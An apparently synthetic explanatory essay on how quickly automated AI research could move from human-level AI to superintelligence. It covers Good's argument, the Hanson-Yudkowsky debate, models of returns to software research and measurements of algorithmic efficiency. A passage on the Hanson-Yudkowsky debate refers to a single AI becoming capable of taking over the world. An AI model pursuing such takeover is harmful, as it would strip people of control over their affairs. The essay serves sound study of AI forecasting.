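# From human-level AI to superintelligence: how fast software progress alone could close the gap

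## What lies between human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Forecasters disagree widely about how much time would pass between the two. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems might take over AI research and speed up the development of their successors.

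Researchers call the most dramatic version of this an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. (Some economists reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.) A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and training methods alone, while the stock of chips stays the same. The paper's 22 co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.

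Full research automation is the point at which AI can do every AI research and development task that people do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the acronym ASARA for such systems and describes them as able to do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

### Where the interval begins and ends

Human-level AI and full research automation might not arrive at the same time. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work. An AI could then do everything a research laboratory needs and still lag behind people at, say, arguing a case in court.

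Suppose full research automation comes in January 2030, human-level AI in January 2031 and superintelligence in July 2032. A forecaster who counts from human-level AI would report an interval of eighteen months, and one who counts from full research automation would report thirty, even though they agree on all three dates.

How long the transition takes depends as much on where it ends as on where it starts. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) puts the start at the point when an AGI can do the work of an AGI research laboratory. A system just clever enough to run a household would not count, because human thinking would still set the pace of research. The paper puts the end at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. If intelligence doubled every two months, one of the speeds the paper considers, it would reach 100 times the human level after about 13 months and 1,000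 times after about 20. At the paper's slower speed of five years per doubling, reaching those levels would take about 33 and 50 years. The paper grants that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range, so "100 times human" is a loose expression at best.

Confusion over end points has also affected real disputes. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the speed of AI self-improvement. Hanson took the claim to be that a single AI could go from unimportant to capable of taking over the world in about a week. He put that at more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, and then two to six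 orders of magnitude (roughly seven to twenty doublings) from there to molecular nanotechnology. Hanson was measuring a much longer stretch, from an AI far weaker than one person to an AI stronger than the whole world economy.

### Good's argument and the step he took for granted

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the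 last invention people need ever make.

Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." They show at most that each machine can design a better one, not how much better it is or how long the design takes.

Machines could keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none ever reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is twice as capable as the one before but takes twice as long to design, so the first doubling takes one year, the second two, and the third four. Capability then rises by the same amount each year, and ten doublings take 1,023 years. Good took for granted that machines able to design better machines must do so at a rising pace.

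The philosopher David Chalmers later stated part of the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This would rule out the shrinking gains of the first example, but not the second example, because it sets no limit on how long each increase takes.

Good also assumed a more capable starting machine than his argument needs. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that an AI could be excellent at computer science and still poor at charming people, and that the process requires only skill at building AI. He guessed that an explosion could begin with an AI much less capable than many fast-running copies of John von Neumann (the mathematician and computing pioneer), but admitted that this guess rested mostly on ignorance.

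### How later writers turned the step into a question

It is unknown how much extra thinking power an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduced it with an analogy to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Engineers describe such a pile by k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached that k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky meant the analogy to supply a vocabulary and said it was not evidence about AI.

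He laid out rival positions on k. A pessimist can say that many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. An AI that invests work *w* then gets back only log(*w*), and reinvesting the proceeds gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000, the successive results, using natural logarithms, are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process stalls almost at once. Someone who puts k just above 1 can point to the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential.

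Yudkowsky expected large returns. He argued that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in bigger or faster brains, which people have never been able to do. He also argued that evolution did not need exponentially more effort to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had needed for the step before. The argument from evolution is weak support because it concerns brains under natural selection, while the issue is how quickly engineers run out of good ideas. Yudkowsky also called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". His more lasting proposal was to write down explicit return curves and test them against the historical record.

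In his earlier debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky made the case for acceleration differently. He argued that human inventions have accumulated for millennia while the brain that produces them has stayed the same, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would change the inventor as well. He expected the resulting curve to be either flat, if the AI was too weak to improve itself much, or explosive ("FOOM") above some threshold.

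Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, he wrote, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the result is usually still ordinary exponential growth. A model that includes only two mutually reinforcing factors and leaves out diminishing returns can produce growth to infinity. A real explosion requires a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it. His criticism of the argument is right, but it doesn't show that the loop is weak. Only measurement could show that, and neither man had the data.

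Hanson also doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and he cited the engineer Douglas Engelbart's team as an example. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the problem was that too little of what the team produced went back into its ability to produce more.

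Hanson was objecting to a scenario in which a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation, and its AI soon outperforms the rest of the world together at innovation or theft. He describes it in a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes, and a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, calls it "brain in a box in a basement". The companies now trying to automate AI research are far larger. They employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that they spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Hanson's objection therefore does not rule out acceleration across a large company or a whole industry. He himself calculated that an economy of emulated human brains would double in a matter of months.

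The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), compressed the question into a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Once AI does most of the design work, each advance adds to optimisation power. Recalcitrance may grow too, as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress speeds up only while optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance. The ratio alone doesn't show whether this will happen, but it separates two quantities that Good did not distinguish.

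### Why software can move fastest

Forethought divides AI progress into three sources, and most later work follows this division. Companies can buy more chips, hardware researchers can design chips that give more computing power for the same price, and AI researchers can improve software. Software here means nearly everything except the hardware: the structure of a model, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding" code that lets a model use tools or work in several copies at once. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, so most of that improvement came from computing power. Fine-tuning on human feedback, which turned predictors of internet text into helpful assistants, was a software advance.

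These sources differ greatly in how soon an improvement can feed back into research. Getting better chips, or more of them, usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Better software runs on chips that a company already owns, and Chan and colleagues note that an improved AI system can join the research effort almost immediately. Training a new model from scratch can still take three months or more, but changes to scaffolding or fine-tuning avoid most of that wait. Yudkowsky borrowed a term from nuclear physics, "prompt critical", to describe an AI that could reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

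The difference in delay is the reason to study software progress with the number of chips held fixed. In practice, companies would keep buying hardware, so Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is, if anything, more likely than a software-only analysis implies.

The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computing power to train a model that scores 80 per cent on a mathematics test. A year later, its researchers find a better training method, and a new model gets the same score with 500 units. Training efficiency has doubled without any change in hardware. Similarly, if running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes half as much computing power for the same work at the same speed, inference efficiency has doubled.

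Some software advances let AI do things that no earlier system could do, however much money was spent running it. Forethought counts these as capability improvements, separate from efficiency improvements. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a company that can train the old model with half the computing power may use the saving to train a larger and more capable one.

Inference efficiency matters so much after full research automation because it sets the size of the workforce. Let *C* be the computing power a company sets aside for running AI researchers and *c* the amount that one AI researcher uses. The number that can run at once is

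*N* = *C* ÷ *c*

If a company has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers, a software improvement that halves *c* lets it run 200,000 on the same chips, or the original 100,000 at up to twice the speed where the hardware allows it. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

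However, *N* counts workers, not discoveries. The 200,000 workers would share the same total computing power for experiments as the 100,000 did, and many might pursue the same ideas. The next doubling of efficiency would also probably be harder to find than the last. It is unclear whether the larger workforce would still find it sooner, which is the modern form of a question Good did not address.

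## When each doubling of software comes faster than the last

A larger AI workforce finds the next software improvement sooner only if its extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty of the search. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that puts effort and difficulty into one equation, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be the algorithmic efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, Jones's law of motion is

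rate of improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The parallel-research exponent, λ, is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, or percentage improvement per month or year:

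growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a constant number of human researchers, the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, have also needed ever more research effort to sustain steady progress.

### Letting AI supply the research labour

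After full research automation, more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in the last equation gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, these factors are 1.41 and 1.19, so the growth rate is about 19 per cent higher than before the doubling.

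The return to software research, *r*, is the ratio λ ÷ β. There are three cases:

- If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling comes faster than the last.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential.
- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Researchers can also check the ratio *r* against history. When labour and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the two effects in Jones's law must cancel, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency then grows *r* times as fast as labour. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, counting 200 people working for a year as twice the effort of 100 people working for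 a year. If cumulative effort doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, *r* would be 2. The paper's range for AI is 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

The derivation treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of research labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden try to include such gains by converting each one into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes that numbers can always make up for ability, since this would mean that some number of first-year computer science students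 could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. The simple model is too cautious in leaving out gains in intelligence and too optimistic in assuming that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one.

### Ten doublings at four values of *r*

Since the growth rate varies as *A*^(λ−β), each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In terms of *r*, the rule is

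next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λ × (1/*r* − 1))

Davidson and Houlden use this rule in their simulations, though they first scale λ down because research also needs computing power for experiments.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling after full research automation takes one month. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
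|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 per cent shorter | 6 days | 5.2 months |
| 1.2 | 6 per cent shorter | 18 days | 7.8 months |
| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 16 per cent longer | 3.8 months | 21 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but the length of the interval depends more on how far *r* is from 1. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 8.7 months when *r* is 1.1 and 12 months when it is 0.9, a fairly small difference for values on opposite sides of the threshold. The difference grows if superintelligence requires more doublings. Thirty would take about 20 months at 1.1 and 55 months at 0.9.

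The starting speed matters just as much. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole process twice as fast. If the first doubling took three months instead of one, ten doublings would take 15.5 months even with *r* at 2. If it took two weeks, they would take less than 11 months with *r* at 0.7. A process that keeps slowing down can therefore finish before one that keeps speeding up, if it starts fast enough.

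Even when *r* stays the same, a higher λ strengthens the acceleration or the slowdown. With *r* at 2, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the time for ten doublings from 5.2 months to 3.3. With *r* at 0.7, the same change lengthens it from 21 months to 53.

### Adding up the feedback paths

Jones's law with AI labour is one possible model of the feedback, but Cunningham and colleagues state a condition that applies more widely. They draw AI development as a diagram with an arrow from each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay the same.

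A feedback path runs from the level of efficiency, through one or more arrows, to the rate at which efficiency improves. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. The sum of all the paths' strengths is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency rises by one per cent. If this total exceeds 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it requires no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

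In Jones's law with AI labour, existing software affects the rate of improvement in two ways. It affects the search for better software directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. Each one per cent gain in efficiency also provides one per cent more AI researchers, who raise the rate of improvement with an elasticity of λ. The total elasticity is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when *r* is above 1.

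In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency affects research both directly and through AI capability. Suppose the direct path has a strength of 0.4, one per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The path through capability then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8. Because the total is below 1, progress slows down even though every link is positive. If one per cent more capability raised the rate of improvement by 1.4 per cent instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

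This approach doesn't require a complete theory of how intelligence turns into discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody has one, because the returns to intelligence and the differences between people and AI are poorly understood. The condition needs only the elasticity at the current state of the technology, which researchers might be able to measure. (A fuller version adds paths in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data.)

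### Why an explosion is not "unquestionable"

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's word "unquestionably", arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop could prevent an intelligence explosion. When research is fully automated, better software always adds research labour, but the added labour may not outweigh the added difficulty of further improvements.

A feedback loop can run for decades without producing an explosion. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that better computer chips power the tools engineers use to design better chips. Jones's law can also reproduce the earlier example of machines that take ever longer to design. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, *r* is one third and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, even though AI does all the research.

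A return below 1 can still produce large gains. With *r* at 0.7, the example above yields a thousandfold improvement in under two years, and Jones's law puts no upper limit on later improvement. Machines could therefore leave human intelligence far behind, as Good predicted, even without the explosion he expected.

A total above 1 doesn't guarantee that acceleration will continue, because the elasticities can change. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Suppose *r* starts at 2 and that limit is 20 doublings away. With λ at 0.5 and a first doubling of one month, the first ten doublings take 5.6 months, only slightly longer than if *r* had stayed at 2. The next nine take about 7 months, and the twentieth takes more than 11 months.

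Progress can also stall if AI is good at improving only part of the software. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI keeps making only one of them more efficient. The total can fall towards 50 units but no further, so efficiency can at most double until the other step improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" likely. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models.

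### Acceleration without infinity

Taken literally, Jones's law with AI labour implies that whenever *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the example, software efficiency would become infinite after 6.3 months if *r* were 2 and after 18 months if it were 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He objects that the usual equations don't distinguish growth that speeds up from growth that reaches infinity.

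Part of the problem is the choice of formula. The usual models make the rate of improvement proportional to *A* raised to some power, and any power above 1 makes *A* reach infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the alternative *A* × log(*A*), which makes growth outpace any exponential but never reach infinity. This formula could apply if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another.

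He puts more weight on the generation time, which is how long a gain takes to complete one feedback loop. In the equations, every improvement speeds up research immediately, whereas real AI researchers have to design, test and often train a successor before they benefit from it. If no loop can be shorter than, say, a day, only a finite number of loops can fit into any finite period. If each loop also adds a finite amount, the total gain over that period is finite.

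The delay can change the numbers a lot. If improvements in the example with *r* at 2 feed back into research only at the end of each month, the first doubling still takes a month. In the following months, software improves by factors of about 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.3, 4.2 and 5.5. The thousandfold improvement arrives after seven months instead of 5.2. At 6.3 months, when the continuous formula reaches infinity, software is about 420 times as efficient as at the start.

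Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero fast enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI doubles computing speeds and so doubles its own speed of work. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and infinitely many rounds end within four years. If instead the tenth round took a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as long, the rounds would shrink too slowly. Their total time would have no limit, so growth would never reach infinity.

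Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from decades for a new way of printing chips to months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) and seconds for better scaffolding. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too. He favours a path in which progress accelerates as AI replaces slow human work, settles into a very fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

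Ord also argues that measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent might look like the start of such growth, but if the pattern continued, capability would stay finite at every date. He would therefore count an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence of an explosion. The objection is sound, but it matters less for the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, which contains a finite number of doublings. The important questions there are whether the feedback stays strong over that range and how short the loop can become. Ord also points out that progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating. A constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

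He also argues that accelerating efficiency need not mean accelerating intelligence on every reasonable scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, while their odds of beating a player of constant strength have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Scores for general intelligence have the same ambiguity.

### Crossing the threshold and falling back

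Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a reproduction number, which plays the same part as *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy:

reproduction number = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that potential left after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If the expression is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, while below 1 its effect dies away.

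Whether a laboratory crosses the threshold depends on how it works as well as on how clever its AI is, because χ is the fraction of the potential gain that the laboratory turns into better successors. With *a* at 3 and σ at 2, the reproduction number is 0.75 for a laboratory where χ is one half and 1.2 for one where χ is four fifths. The second laboratory might just be better at checking its AI's ideas and putting them to use, and people could still do much of that work.

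In Burtsev's model, more money or more researchers can make AI improve faster without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-amplifying. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for a while. The delay before an improvement feeds back into research limits how fast gains can amplify. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, the effect of a small gain can double at most once every six months, however much a company spends.

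He also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none of them crosses it alone. If two equal laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each picks up improvements from the other with a strength of 0.5, their combined reproduction number is 1.2. A measurement inside a single company could miss this feedback.

Burtsev's simulations illustrate how much the length of the transition could depend on the strength of the loop. He measures capability on a scale from 0, the level of today's AI, to 1, the limit of the current research paradigm, and places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. He then varies only *a*, with a delay of half a year:

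| Strength of feedback, *a* | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When *a* is 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still comes about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. When *a* is 3, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1, then falls back below it well before human-level AI arrives. The wait between human-level AI and superintelligence still shrinks from 72 years to 12, because the AI keeps the capability it gained during the brief amplification.

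Burtsev presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. He chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, but no direct measurements constrain the feedback strengths or the rate at which research gets harder. He also chose by hand where to place human-level AI and superintelligence on the scale, and moving either one would change every interval in the table.

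## How fast algorithmic efficiency has improved

The one-month doubling in the earlier examples was an assumption, but researchers can measure how fast software has improved. They fix a level of performance, find how much computing power a model needed to reach it in successive years, and take the ratio. If the best method of 2020 needed 900 units of computing power to reach some score and the best method of 2022 needed 100, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or 3x a year. Some studies instead report a halving time, the number of months it takes for the computing power needed to fall by half. At 3x a year the halving time is 7.6 months, and at 10x a year it is 3.6 months.

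Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from about 1.1x to 60x a year. Measurement error explains part of the range, but the studies also measure different things. Some count only gains in the first stage of training, while others include everything that makes a model useful. They also differ in whether they track the most advanced models or how little compute a latecomer needs to match an older one.

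### From image classifiers to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tested how much computing power image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. They rebuilt popular open-source classifiers and compared their accuracy with AlexNet's on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the computing power needed had fallen 44-fold, or 1.7x a year. Progress in machine translation was faster. A 2017 transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less computing power, an improvement of almost 4x a year.

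Retraining old models gives a clean comparison, but only for the models and the score that the researchers pick. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) instead fitted a statistical model to the results of many image classifiers. It found a halving time of nine months, or 2.5x a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, or 8x to 1.4x a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to pretraining. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, another standard collection. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error in guessing the next word) from its number of parameters, *P*, and the amount of text it trained on, *D*:

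loss = *a* ÷ *P*^*m* + *b* ÷ *D*^*n*

The constants *a*, *b*, *m* and *n* come from fitting the equation to the data. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of text count for more over time. For example, a model with 100 million parameters might predict text as well as one with 150 million from the year before. Training compute is roughly proportional to *P* × *D*, so the two gains multiply. If the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the text needed halves every 12 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

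The fitted estimate is that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year that later writers often round to 3x. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3x down to 1.8x a year. Even 1.8x is faster than Moore's law, under which hardware doubles in power every two years, or 1.4x a year. Better algorithms made software for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, only about nine times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020.

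From 2014 to 2023 the central estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues warn that this is an extrapolation, and that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. The computing power developers used grew about a millionfold in the same years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to that growth and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

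Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of better methods from those of size. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, argues that correcting for such correlations could shrink the estimated total by about a factor of ten. The correction affects the yearly rate much less than the total, since a total of 2,200x over nine years would be 2.4x a year.

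### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much the computing power needed to reach the same loss changed. Most of the modern components reduced it by less than a factor of two.

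The savings also overlapped. If the individual gains simply multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues added rough estimates from the literature for three improvements they had not tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This raised the total efficiency gain to about 76x, or 1.5x a year between 2012 and 2023.

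They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power. Extending the curves to the amounts of computing power used for training in 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage.

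Developers have also improved efficiency by changing how they divide computing power between larger models and more training text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computing power would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, in a paper known for its Chinchilla model, that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of training in 2023, this switch reduces the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7.

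All the other improvements counted contribute only a factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360x over eleven years, or 2.1x a year. (Cunningham and colleagues cite the work as finding 2.5x at the frontier and 1.5x at small scale.) The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight. Without them, the gain is about 1.1x a year.

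If most gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. Suppose a company adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and trains a larger version every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's lead widens with scale. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the models would stay twice as efficient, so the growth rate would be zero. Fast historical growth relative to an old design therefore doesn't show that new models are still improving on recent ones.

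Ho and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that the transformer accounted for most of the efficiency gains. When they split their data at 2018, just after the transformer's invention, progress was slightly faster in the later period. But training budgets kept growing, so the same pattern would appear if the transformer's lead over older architectures widened with more compute.

The bigger weakness is the extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 pieces of text per parameter. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per piece, the 2023 computing budget is about 65,000 times larger than that model's. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25 per cent moves the total to 485 or 35,860, depending on the direction. That is 1.8x to 2.6x a year, and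 the range of totals includes the 22,000 they set out to explain. They also note that more careful tuning might make LSTMs scale better. Their evidence that the transformer's lead grows with scale is strong within the range they tested, but the size of the lead in 2023 remains uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, and suggest this was because training budgets were growing quickly. Developers so had an incentive to look for methods that work well in large runs, and little incentive to look for ones that help small runs. On this view, the record may understate how much progress researchers could make with a fixed stock of chips.

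Cunningham and colleagues also write that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or 2.5x a year. The transformer cannot explain this gain, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. However, they cite no source for the figure, and training time is not quite the same as computing power, because some advances, such as FlashAttention, make chips finish sooner without reducing the number of calculations.

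### How much of the gain is better data

If a new model reaches the same loss with half as much text, its algorithm may learn faster or its text may be better. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, so their estimate of 2.7x a year includes both. Forecasters usually count as algorithmic progress whatever improvement remains after they subtract the effect of more computing power. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that better data explains most of this remainder. Beren also thinks that real algorithmic advances had begun to matter more by 2025, such as methods that made reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) work for language models, a new attention mechanism from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

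*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, compares the gains from successive public recipes for building a model with the gains from successive public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model, and include new optimisers and activation functions. The datasets begin with OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens (pieces of text) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later sets include UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

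The data accounted for most of the improvement. Patel and Han caution against concluding from this that the work on models mattered much less in those years. Their experiments were small and covered only pretraining, so they could have missed gains that grow with scale.

This result is compatible with the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, which attributes a large share of the efficiency gains to the transformer. The transformer dates from 2017, before the period Patel and Han studied, so it could be the main source of gains from 2012 to 2023 while better data was the main source after 2019.

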